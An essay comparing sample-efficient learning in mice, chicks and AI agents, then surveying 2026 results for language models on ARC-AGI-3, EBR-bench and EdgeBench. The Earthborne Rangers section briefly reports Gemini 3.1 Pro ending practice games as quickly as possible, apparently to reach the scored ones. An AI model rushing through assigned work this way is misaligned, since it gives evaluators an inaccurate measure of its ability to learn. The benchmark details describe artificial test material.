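In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues connected a mouse's cage to a dark labyrinth and left the animal alone for the night. The path to each of the labyrinth's 64 dead ends passed through six forks. One dead end supplied a drop of water, at most once every 90 seconds. All ten thirsty mice found the water within 2,000 seconds, and after about ten drops they could run to it efficiently from the entrance. Most still knew the way after the researchers turned the labyrinth around, so they were not just following a scent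 trail.

A mouse has three options at each of the six forks, so describing the route takes 6 × log₂ 3 ≈ 9.5 bits. The mice thus learned about one bit per reward. In a standard laboratory task, mice have to learn only one bit in total, which is whether to turn a small wheel toward or away from the side where a light appears. Yet they need about 5,000 rewards to learn this and still make many mistakes. By these figures, they learn about 5,000 times as much per reward in the labyrinth.

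This comparison is especially useful because both learners are mice. It seems likely that mice come prepared for tunnels but not for wheels, since a superior general method of learning should have helped them learn the wheel quickly too. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that learning may also be slow because a mouse shut in a small apparatus has no way to explore except by giving wrong answers.

The mice also had more experience than the ten drops of water they received. A mouse in the labyrinth makes about 2,000 decisions an hour and spends most of its time exploring. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, modelled learning in a similar maze and concluded that much of it happens before the first reward, while the animal builds a model of its surroundings. This fits Tolman's finding that rats learn about a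 maze even when it has no food in it. A comparison of mice with machines should therefore count steps as well as rewards.

The same group's earlier paper, *Mice in the Manhattan Maze* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024), also found that mice learn to learn. They needed about ten round trips to master a route with nine turns, but on the second day they learned new routes in about three. Their first trip back took about half as long as their first trip out, though they had never travelled in that direction. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, eight mice learned four mazes in turn and took fewer unnecessary steps as they got to know each one.

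Zheng and colleagues also tested mutant mice born without a hippocampus and most of the neocortex, the regions neuroscientists usually credit with rapid learning and memory. The mutants took two to three times as long to solve the first maze, but they learned several routes and got faster at new ones. One could still solve a familiar maze after a 34-day break. The 2026 paper attributes their slow start mainly to inefficient exploration. Fast maze learning in mice therefore does not strictly depend on the brain regions that engineers most often hope to imitate.

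### The same arena for mice and machines

In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) built a maze for mice and a simulation of it for reinforcement learning agents. Eight thirsty mice had to cross a hexagonal arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot hunted them and blew air at them if it got close. The simulated agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 if the robot caught it. The agent used TD-MPC2, a method that learns to predict the results of actions and uses the predictions to plan.

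The mice and agents had similar success rates, with mice reaching the water safely in 86% of attempts and agents in about 80%. But the mice avoided the robot after a single puff of air, while the agents usually needed several. The mice also waited near the entrance, kept close to the walls and visited 77% of the arena. The agents took direct routes and visited 21%. The two groups' patterns of movement overlapped by only 20.9%.

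Han and colleagues then made two changes to the agent. They multiplied the penalties in its memory by 200 when it learned from them, and made it avoid actions whose value it was unsure about. The overlap rose to 86.1%. Much of the difference in behaviour therefore came from how strongly a bad experience counted, which for a mouse is probably largely innate. Losing one point when caught gives an agent little incentive to hide. However, the researchers designed the changes after studying the mice, and the overlap measures where the agents went rather than how quickly they learned.

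The Animal-AI project tested a wider range of abilities. In 2019 Matthew Crosby and colleagues ran a competition in a simulated arena with walls, ramps, transparent barriers and food. They based its tasks on experiments in animal psychology, such as finding food that has rolled out of sight or taking a detour around a barrier. Entrants knew what kinds of objects could appear and could train their agents in their own arenas, but they did not see the tests in advance. The best agents were good at simply fetching food but often failed when they had to remember where it had gone.

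In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues gave some of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten. The children did about as well as the machines in basic navigation and much better in tests of detours and hidden objects. Neither group did well with tools. The tasks were fair, but the comparison did not control for experience, and children of that age have had years of it with real objects. In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues connected language models to the arena. The models could do some of the tasks without special training, but not as well as children. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

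### Two hours of Atari

Video games offer a simpler way to limit experience, because the experimenter can count every frame. The best-known test, Atari 100k, gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 old Atari games. Each step lasts four frames, so the total is 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours at 60 frames a second. Human testers had practised for about two hours when researchers recorded the scores that serve as the baseline. The usual measure is

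normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play).

Random play therefore scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1. If random play earns 100 points, the human 1,100 and the agent 1,300, the agent's normalised score is 1.2.

In 2015 DeepMind's DQN learned Atari games from about 38 days of play each. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021, was the first agent to exceed the human baseline after two hours of play per game. Its mean score was about 1.9 and its median slightly above 1, where 1 matches the human baseline. It learned a model that predicted how its moves would change the game and what reward would follow. Before each move, it used this model to try out dozens of possibilities. As the model improved, it also used it to review old games and work out what it should have done.

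BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") reached a similar level in 2023 without imagining anything. Max Schwarzer and colleagues made the network much larger than usual and trained it intensively on a record of its own play. They updated it eight times for every step in the game, using a batch of 32 remembered steps each time, so it went over each step about 250 times on average. Large networks had usually done worse on so little experience. BBF avoided this by using weight decay and by partly resetting the network at intervals, so that it learned again from the same record. Kim and colleagues later used weight decay for the same purpose with text.

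EfficientZero V2 followed in 2024 with a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. The mean is much higher because the agent far surpasses people in a few games. It still struggles badly with some games where rewards are rare and exploration takes a long time.

Simulated practice can even replace practice in the real game. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. It learned to simulate the game from the video, then practised inside the simulation. It went on to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of actions, without having practised in the real game. It needed the players' key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of those hours to learn most of what an action does.

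These agents need less data because they do a great deal of computation on each real step. Whether this makes them as efficient as animals depends on whether one counts only real experience or also imagined and replayed experience. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, compares them with AlphaZero, a board game program that trained on about 40 million games against itself. Even if later work showed that it needed only 100 real games and could have imagined the rest, he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. He adds that a person replaying a memory is not paying attention to anything new, so replay replaces new experience rather than adding to it.

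The objection is fair if the aim is to find out whether a machine learns the way a brain does. It matters less to someone who wants a robot to learn from few accidents, because imagined accidents do no damage. Rats also replay routes in the hippocampus while they rest. But Zheng's mutant mice learn mazes quickly without a hippocampus, so this form of replay cannot be essential.

### Minutes of adaptation after a vast education

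DeepMind's AdA agent, presented in 2023, gets only brief experience with each new task but has nearly unlimited earlier experience. It acts in a simulated three-dimensional world where tasks have hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. The agent gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones. DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from a space of more than 10^40 possibilities, and kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it.

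When AdA was then given tasks that people had written by hand, it worked out the rules and improved within minutes, about as fast as human players. Its weights stayed frozen during these tests, so it learned in context by trial and error, using its memory of each result in the next attempt. Larger networks with longer memories adapted better. Current language models adapt in much the same way when they play an unfamiliar game with a record of earlier attempts in their input.

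AdA resembles Harlow's monkeys, who learned to solve a new puzzle in two trials after practicing on hundreds of others. But AdA had far more practice than the monkeys, at billions of steps, and the skill it learned suits its own world and would be no use in a real kitchen. Still, nobody programmed it with a strategy for experimenting. Ordinary training on enough varied tasks produced fast learning, so this ability of animals does not seem to require a new learning rule.

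### Is the difference already there at birth?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that animals are born with evolved wiring that underlies most of what they do, and that they are not much better than machines at learning. A foal, for example, walks within hours of birth, far too soon to have learned it by trial and error.

The genome cannot list this wiring connection by connection. Specifying which of a mouse's 100 million neurons a synapse leads to takes about 27 bits, and a mouse has at least 10^11 synapses, so a full list would need at least 2.7 × 10^12 bits. The mouse genome has about 2.7 billion letters of two bits each, or 5.4 × 10^9 bits, which is 500 times too few. The genome can therefore hold only general rules for growing a brain. Zador called this the genomic bottleneck and saw an advantage in it, because a rule that must fit into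 so little space is likely to be useful in many situations.

In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues compressed the weights of trained artificial networks by several orders of magnitude into a small "genome", then used it to build new networks. Before any training, the new networks performed almost as well as the trained originals. On complex problems, they were also better at learning new tasks. This shows that a small genome can encode a lot of ability, though the researchers already had a trained network to compress. Evolution had to find its rules by selection, and nobody knows how to estimate closely how much computation that took.

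The animal experiments mostly support Zador. Those with the labyrinth and the wheel show how much the task matters to a mouse. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* shows how innate and learned knowledge can work together. Mice in a new arena learned the routes to a shelter while exploring, before anything had threatened them, and later tended to escape by the shortest one. They had to learn the layout, but they didn't have to be taught to prefer a short route to safety.

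Pandey and colleagues also found in their chick experiments that built-in structure could substitute for experience, but that learning could more than make up for having less of it. Their untrained convolutional networks scored 60.1% with 10 layers and 76.1% with 34, where guessing would give 50%. The deeper network scored higher because each layer adds more built-in assumptions about images. After training with the best method, the 10-layer network reached 88.9%, while the 34-layer network gained only about four points.

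However, not everything an animal has at birth comes directly from its genes. Before an animal opens its eyes, waves of spontaneous activity pass across its retina and help organise the visual system. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated waves. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later ones to shapes, and units in later layers responded to larger parts of the image. Newborn visual systems have the same three features, and the untrained transformers had none.

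A genome that produces such waves does not need to describe the wiring they lead to. A similar approach works for language models. In 2026 Lee and colleagues trained a model on patterns from simple random rules before showing it any text, and it then learned from text about 1.5 times as fast. Starting with these patterns helped more than starting with ten times as much ordinary web text. A small generator of practice material may therefore give machines a prior with less computation than a long search like evolution's.

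Much of people's advantage comes from what they learned earlier in life. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, monsters or keys. Hiding most of the clues to what the objects were raised the time people needed to finish from under two minutes to more than twenty. Most of the changes barely affected a machine that learned from scratch. In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues did the reverse, giving a program general notions of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned Atari-style games nearly as quickly as people. So a person and an untrained network that each play Atari for two hours have not had the same amount of experience.

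### A better way to learn?

Byrnes agrees that it is misleading to compare an adult's few hours of practice with a machine's entire training. But he argues that an important gap would remain even with equal data, because no known general-purpose algorithm could train on the equivalent of a childhood and then learn a new adult skill in a few dozen hours. He expects that closing the gap will take a better form of reinforcement learning, in which the system learns a model of the world and plans with it. He also points out that people who are both deaf and blind are about as intelligent as others, although they lack nearly all of the sensory data that supposedly explains people's advantage over machines.

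This last point is a strong argument against explaining human learning by how much people see, but a weaker one against Zador's explanation, which does not depend on the amount of data.

The evidence for a better learning rule, in the sense of a better formula for adjusting connections, is not encouraging. Most artificial networks use backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to the error by passing information backwards through the layers. Brains probably do not do this, but the rules researchers have devised that a brain could follow have usually performed worse than backpropagation or no better. Pandey's team tested one such rule on the chicks' task, and it matched the chicks but needed no less experience than the standard methods.

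Byrnes's idea is about the whole system, so these results do not refute it. Zheng's conclusion that mice build a model of the maze before they find any water supports it. The mutant mice fit his case less well. Part of his case is that the neocortex runs one general learning algorithm throughout, but these mice show that animals can learn fast, at least in mazes, with hardly any neocortex.

### Gwern's very large networks

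The essayist Gwern Branwen proposes a different explanation in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He thinks current models reach a low error in the easiest way, by memorising facts and picking up superficial regularities. These work well on familiar material but fail on hard or unusual cases. People remember very little of what they read, but they are harder to fool. He thinks ordinary networks could generalise as people do if they were much larger and were trained in an unusual way on much less data.

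He starts with an effect called grokking. When researchers train a small network on a simple arithmetic problem, it may soon memorise the answers, so that it gets every training example right but almost every new one wrong. If they keep training it long past this point, it sometimes replaces the memorised answers with a general method and begins to get new examples right as well. Weight decay makes this change more likely because it discourages memorising.

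Gwern wants to produce this change deliberately in a large model. His recipe is roughly as follows:

1. Build a network with perhaps 100 trillion weights, around the usual rough figure for the synapses in a human brain.
2. Train it on a small, varied and carefully chosen collection of text, on the order of 100 million words. A child hears about that many by the age of twelve.
3. Repeatedly raise the step size of the training updates far above normal and lower it again. The large steps should throw, or "catapult", the network out of solutions based on memorising, and the small ones should let it settle into a better one.

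He predicts that such a model would look worse than ordinary ones for most of its training and would know few facts. He expects it would eventually be much better at hard problems and at resisting pictures or text designed to mislead it. Developers could easily miss the effect, because they usually stop training runs that look unpromising.

Some of the evidence supports Gwern. BBF and Kim's text models both benefited from larger networks once the training method prevented memorising. But the gains were modest, and in Kim's experiments the exponent for data hardly changed, whereas Gwern's proposal requires a new learning curve. According to the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model with standard training would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of seven. Gwern can correctly reply that the formula describes the method he wants to replace, but his proposal still lacks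 direct support.

Mice are also a problem for Gwern's proposal. A mouse's brain has 10^11 to 10^12 synapses, which is not vastly more than the 1.75 × 10^11 weights GPT-3 already had in 2020, and snails learn taste aversions with far smaller brains. The size of a mouse's brain evidently doesn't help it as much with the wheel as with the labyrinth, which weakens a possible reply from Gwern that the brain is enormous compared with what a mouse has to learn. His proposal may explain some of what is special about human thought better than it explains fast learning in small animals.

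### Experiments that could decide

Garimella's test with backgrounds is a good place to compare the explanations, because chicks pass it and the machines failed. It also needs only a simulated chamber and a few days' worth of images. Researchers could keep the images the same for every network and change one thing at a time. One network would start from random weights, another would first learn from simulated retinal waves, and a third would start from random weights but be far larger and follow Gwern's training schedule. A separate comparison would give animals and ordinary networks an arbitrary task for which evolution has not prepared the animals. The explanations predict different results:

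| Explanation of the gap | Animals on an arbitrary task | Network that first learns from retinal waves | Very large network with Gwern's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate priors | lose most of their advantage | passes, if the waves supply the right prior | fails |
| A better way to learn | keep their advantage | fails | fails |
| Size and training method | keep their advantage, more so with larger brains | fails | passes |

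More than one network might pass, which would mean there are several ways to close the gap. The second explanation is the hardest to confirm, because nobody can yet write down the better method and put it into a network. If both altered networks failed, it might also be because the waves were the wrong prior or the large network was not large enough.

The arbitrary task also needs care, since the wheel experiment doesn't show whether mice learn slowly because the rule is unnatural or because they dislike the apparatus. Rosenberg's labyrinth could be used to test this. Experimenters could play one of two tones when a mouse enters, with the tone determining which of two dead ends has water. The mouse would be as free to explore as before, and once it knew the routes, it would have only one more bit to learn. If it needed about ten more drops, the apparatus would explain the slow learning with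 the wheel, and the case for a better general way of learning would be stronger. If it needed thousands, Zador's explanation would be hard to reject.

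## How well current models pick up unfamiliar games and tasks

Researchers can raise a chick that has seen only one object, but a language model has read much of what people have written, so nobody can match its experience to an animal's. Researchers can still give the model a game it has never seen and measure how much practice it needs. Like the AdA agent, the model keeps its weights fixed while it plays, so it can learn only through its current input and its own notes. Results on these tests changed so much during 2026 that some conclusions from July no longer hold.

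### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is part of a series of tests started by the AI researcher François Chollet. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in late March 2026. It consists of turn-based puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid, each with several levels. Players aren't told the rules or what counts as winning, so they have to work out both by acting and watching what changes.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the player needs. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation first tried the games on about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that tries everything may finish a level and still score badly. Computation between actions doesn't affect the score, so the test measures sample efficiency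 within the game fairly directly.

A score of 100% is better than the average person's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester at about 48%. The average is below 100% because the baseline leaves out people who failed a level, and half of those who finished needed at least as many actions as the median.

At the launch every leading model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported. The foundation then reviewed 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and concluded that recurring reasoning mistakes explained the low scores, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By late July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had raised the record to 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness.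 The foundation published its results for the year on 4 December, and Claude Fable 5.2 led on that harness with 81.2% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

### How much of the failure was forgetting

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's engineers found from the runs that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves with brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

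The engineers turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises an overlong conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

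OpenAI benefits when its models score better, but Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he told critics that general settings are fair if every customer can use them, nobody developed them for the test, and testers state the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes two kinds of score. One uses a standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other uses a provider adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

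| Model | Notes only | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games, OpenAI's test) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

More reasoning did not fully make up for a poor memory when the foundation ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard harness, which left Astra with only its notes, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and more reasoning mostly helped. With the provider adapter, which gave it a better memory, all six scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%. Astra therefore did much better with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the standard harness at full effort. The whole test also cost slightly less, at $23,457 against $26,098. There was presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve at the lowest setting, so compaction and the record of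 play may account for much of the adapter's benefit.

With the adapter and full effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency even after machines could finish the games. They did not keep it. Astra does pay for its few actions with a great deal of computation, as the best Atari agents do. The foundation estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity, while Astra's run at full effort cost over $17,000 for the whole set of games. (The price of a model covers much more than electricity, so the true gap in energy must be smaller than these figures suggest.)

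The provider adapter seems to give the fairer comparison with people, because it lets a model remember what it was just thinking, as they do. Under the standard harness, a model can recall its earlier thinking only through its notes, so the test measures how well it judges what will be worth knowing later. Astra did this well, inventing a shorthand for each game that recorded the lengths of moving parts, the positions of controls and the order in which it planned to use them. When another harness let it run code, it wrote a small program to navigate a maze, then added others for fights and for guards on patrol. The human testers had no such tools, so the foundation doesn't compare those runs with theirs.

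ARC-AGI-3 covers only part of what animals do. Its games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. The score also doesn't measure whether a model could still play a game weeks later. The foundation does not take Astra's result as proof of general intelligence.

### The same games on one graphics card

The foundation also runs a competition whose entries must run offline on modest hardware. A team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part in December with 72.56%. It had won an earlier stage in June with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python programs, according to ARC Prize.

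*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open Qwen model, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard using a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent guesses a rule of the game and tests it with a short series of actions. It then records the guess as confirmed or rejected, and saves any script that may be useful again. The agent keeps these records and scripts when its input fills up and it has to start with a fresh one. The model's weights do not change in response to the test games, and Frieder credits the score to many small design choices rather than any single one.

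Progress was just as fast on ARC-AGI-2, an older test in which the system sees a few solved examples of a visual puzzle and has to infer the rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning score in 2025 was 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. A year later the winner scored 91.25%. Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The model is thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, which came out in 2020, so small size alone can't explain why earlier entries scored lower.

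### A board game that models did not learn

A longer game can show whether a model carries lessons from one attempt to the next. Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers, a board game played mostly with cards, in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. It is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised good play. An experienced player takes two to four hours to play the part that Epoch uses.

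In the EBR-bench test, a model repeatedly plays the same opening and can reach up to 21 objectives each time. It has the rulebook and may keep notes. It is told that only its last few attempts count, so it can experiment in the earlier ones.

On 1 July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. They scored better than models from the year before, but only because they started at a higher level.

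Their main weakness was in handling fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Epoch's figures fit a simple formula for a deck of 24 cards, if the player draws one card in each round and loses *f* more to fatigue:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + *f*).

An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and so gets 15 rounds, while random play loses 3.5 and gets 5.3. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got 7.7 rounds, closer to random play than to the expert. They had plenty of chances over thirty playthroughs to notice that losing fewer cards gave them more rounds.

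The models also explored very little. There are 32 basic types of deck, and the best deck can earn perhaps twice as much as the worst, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games. Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than some older models did. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended several practice games as quickly as it could, apparently to get to the games that counted. Harlow's monkeys, by contrast, explored too much.

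Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. With it, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which suggests that they not only wrote poor notes but also could not make full use of good ones. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, but it also left the models less to learn for themselves.

### What changed between July and December

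The first report used one expert for its human comparison. From mid-July to mid-August, Epoch AI paid 15 people to learn the game Earthborne Rangers with the same information as the models and a similar text interface, though two dropped out. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the best human score so far is 21 out of 21. The players were not a random sample of beginners, because they came from the researchers' own circles and some already knew the game.

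Epoch hired Generality Labs, a company that audits AI tests, to look for flaws. In a July review, the auditors praised the game but thought the set-up might hide some of the models' ability to learn. Agents could carry lessons forward only through notes and compaction summaries, and their notes contained contradictions and were full of anecdotes. The auditors suggested making the agents tidy their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the skill it wants to measure.

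Epoch had just adopted a better measure of learning. One run gives the model eight practice games and then two that count, while a separate run gives it only the two that count. In both, the better of the two counted games is the score, and

learning score = score with practice − score without practice.

This removes what the model could already do at the start. At the time of the audit, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero.

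GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page on the work of the researcher who leads the project. The card lets a player bypass much of the travel and fatigue that make the game hard. The best human player had also relied on it, and earlier models had used it, but not to its full potential. Epoch banned the card in September because it wanted to measure more than the discovery of one trick. The ban made no significant difference to the results of the other leading models that Epoch checked. I would still count finding the card as skill at the game, though it isn't clear how much of that skill came from practice.

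By October the learning scores had risen. In one experimental setting, practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives and other leading models complete two or three more. Epoch also noticed that more capable models took better notes.

In the most recent result, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The conclusion from July therefore no longer holds for the best models.

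The claim that models learn "almost as much as humans" needs some care, because Epoch measured learning differently in the two groups. A person can't play the first two games twice, once as practice and once in earnest, so Epoch subtracts each person's score in the first two games from their score in the last two. If people take the first games less seriously, this method may exaggerate how much they learn, and the models would be even closer to them than the comparison suggests. The human group was also small, with only thirteen people.

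### Twelve hours on one task

In the same month that Epoch found no learning from practice, researchers at ByteDance Seed, the AI lab of the company behind TikTok, found a lot of it in some of the same models. Their test, EdgeBench, has 134 long tasks in areas such as software, science, mathematical proof and games. *EdgeBench* (2026) estimates that a human expert would need an average of 57 hours per task. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can run its own checks at any time and submit its work to a separate judge that returns a score or other feedback. The results draw on roughly 38,000 hours of agent work.

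Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far followed a curve that the researchers call log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

Here *t* is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half the ceiling, and β determines how steeply the score rises. If t_mid is one hour and β is 1, the agent reaches 50% of its ceiling after one hour, 75% after three and 90% after nine, so each further gain takes much longer than the last. Opus 4.8 had 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after twelve.

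The curve fits the averages almost perfectly, and a fit to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest to within about a point. The researchers explain it by supposing that each solved part of a task helps with the unsolved parts. Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. If *x* is the share already solved, this gives

dx / d(log t) = β *x* (1 − *x*),

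and solving the equation produces the curve above.

But on individual tasks, the agents' scores stay flat for hours, jump, or follow no clear pattern, which averaging hides. In one task, an agent had to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational wave. It submitted its work 224 times, and only 27 submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. Its largest gain came within a single hour, after feedback showed which part of its work was limiting its score.

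If an agent solved each task in one sudden leap, early on some tasks and late on others, its average score over 134 tasks would still rise smoothly. With a suitable spread of solving times, the average would follow exactly the same formula. The good fit is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' explanation. Three other S-shaped curves also fit nearly as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for the researchers' formula.

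A second reason for caution is that these curves show the best score so far, which can never fall and tends to rise even if an agent only keeps guessing. The researchers checked this by giving Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts with everything erased in between. The continuous runs reached 43.0 points, and the best of the separate attempts reached 36.1. Experience did help, but repeated fresh starts reached about 84% of the continuous runs' score.

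The most likely reason Opus 4.8 learned on EdgeBench but not in Earthborne Rangers is that an EdgeBench agent keeps its work. If it improves a program, the improvement remains whether or not the agent has learned anything general about programming. In the board game, each playthrough starts from nothing, and only the lessons carry over. EdgeBench also gives more frequent feedback, which often points to the fault. EdgeBench therefore seems to measure a mixture of learning and steady repair, while EBR-bench comes closer to measuring learning alone.

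To compare models from different dates, the researchers also picked 18 tasks on which all the models did about equally badly at the first attempt, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the trend among the leading models is a doubling roughly every three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions were improvements, so their larger gains did not come simply from submitting more often.

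The trend is striking, but it covers less than a year and only 18 tasks. It also can't continue for long on this scale, because the average starting score was about 7 out of 100, which leaves at most about 93 points to gain. Models that do equally well on the first attempt may also differ in what they know. A newer model may know more about the subject but need some feedback before it can apply that knowledge, which would look like faster learning.

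### Compute, training or memory

Epoch tests leading models on Slay the Spire, a computer game about building a deck of cards. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models could barely win a few months earlier and now win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% of runs at the hardest setting, while top human players win an estimated 85%. But the game is nearly ten years old and the models were trained on a lot of writing about it, so their skill may not show that they can learn an unfamiliar game.

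Epoch therefore also tried the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with about 95% for top players. That setting is easier than the original's hardest. Prior knowledge of the first game evidently doesn't fully explain Astra's results. Still, these figures measure how well a model plays, and a model could play well without improving from one run to the next.

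The gains on ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench are more informative. More compute, training on similar games, and better memory tools could each explain them.

Better memory tools raised Astra's score by more than 35 points with no change to the model, a larger gain than from raising reasoning effort from none to the highest setting. In *EdgeBench*, Opus 4.8 scored about four to six points higher throughout when it could hold a million tokens in its input instead of 200,000, even though it could save files in both cases. But a larger memory is not always better. In one of Epoch's comparisons, when the harness summarised the model's history earlier, GPT-5.5 did 13 percentage points better at Earthborne Rangers and Claude Fable 5 did 12 points worse.

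Memory tools cannot explain the whole gain. The models themselves must have improved too, because scores also rose from below 1% to 81.2% on the harness that keeps only notes. More training compute may have contributed, but it's impossible to tell how much from the scores, and Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent progress. Compute at the time of play was evidently not the main obstacle, because an entry running on a single graphics card came close to the best commercial models on the standard harness. However, that entry depends on a large model that someone else had already trained.

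It is hardest to tell how much of the models' performance came from training on similar games. The foundation keeps its test games secret, so no model can have memorised them. But 25 examples are public, and a developer could easily produce thousands of games in the same style. Frieder's system stores records of its own play for later reinforcement learning, and one submission used weights trained this way. Epoch suggested in July that focused training would probably improve play at Earthborne Rangers and that companies had not made it a priority. Companies have known about the test since then.

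If such training is the cause, the models have learned to learn roughly as Harlow's monkeys did. That would be a real ability to learn, but with a limited range, and we don't yet know how limited. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, with about as much background as a new employee would get. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, and the models were weakest at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Each model had only one attempt, so the test doesn't show how they would have done with practice.

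### Is keeping notes a kind of learning?

If a model's folder of notes counts as part of the system, then the system learns in the usual sense, because experience has a lasting effect on what it does. A model that reads its own note that reckless play drains the deck, and then plays more carefully, has learned something. It seems arbitrary to deny this just because the lesson is in a file and not in the weights. People also rely on notebooks, though they would still know a good deal without them.

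How models compare with animals depends on what they have to learn. Notes can last unchanged for years, and another model can use them at once, whereas a rat can't pass on what it has learned in this way. But notes work less well for skills than for facts. Some models barely improved with Epoch's strategy guide even though its advice was right, much as a beginner who has read a chess book still loses to a club player. The later gains show that stronger models can get more out of written advice, so this limit is less strict than it looked in July.

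Space for notes is also limited. A model has to find and read a note to use it, whereas a mouse can enter a maze without reviewing everything it has ever learned. Finding the right note is easy with one game, but after a year of varied work, the folder might hold thousands of lessons, some out of date and some contradicting others. The auditors saw early signs of this after a handful of playthroughs.

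The best current models need fewer actions than people in new games, so they strongly show the first of the five properties that the animal experiments suggested. Current models also explore without instructions in ARC-AGI-3, though in July they explored a longer game poorly. They learn while they work, as long as something preserves their reasoning or notes. These tests barely measure the other two properties, retention over a long time and transfer between very different tasks.

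A direct test would give a model one folder for notes and a hundred different games over several weeks, and bring back the early games without warning. The results would show whether the model remembered what it had learned, and whether it picked up the last new games faster than the first. If it did well on both, notes would be good enough for many practical purposes. If the folder became too long to search or too disorganized to rely on, developers would have a strong reason to store lessons in the model's weights instead.

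## Learning that changes the model itself while it works

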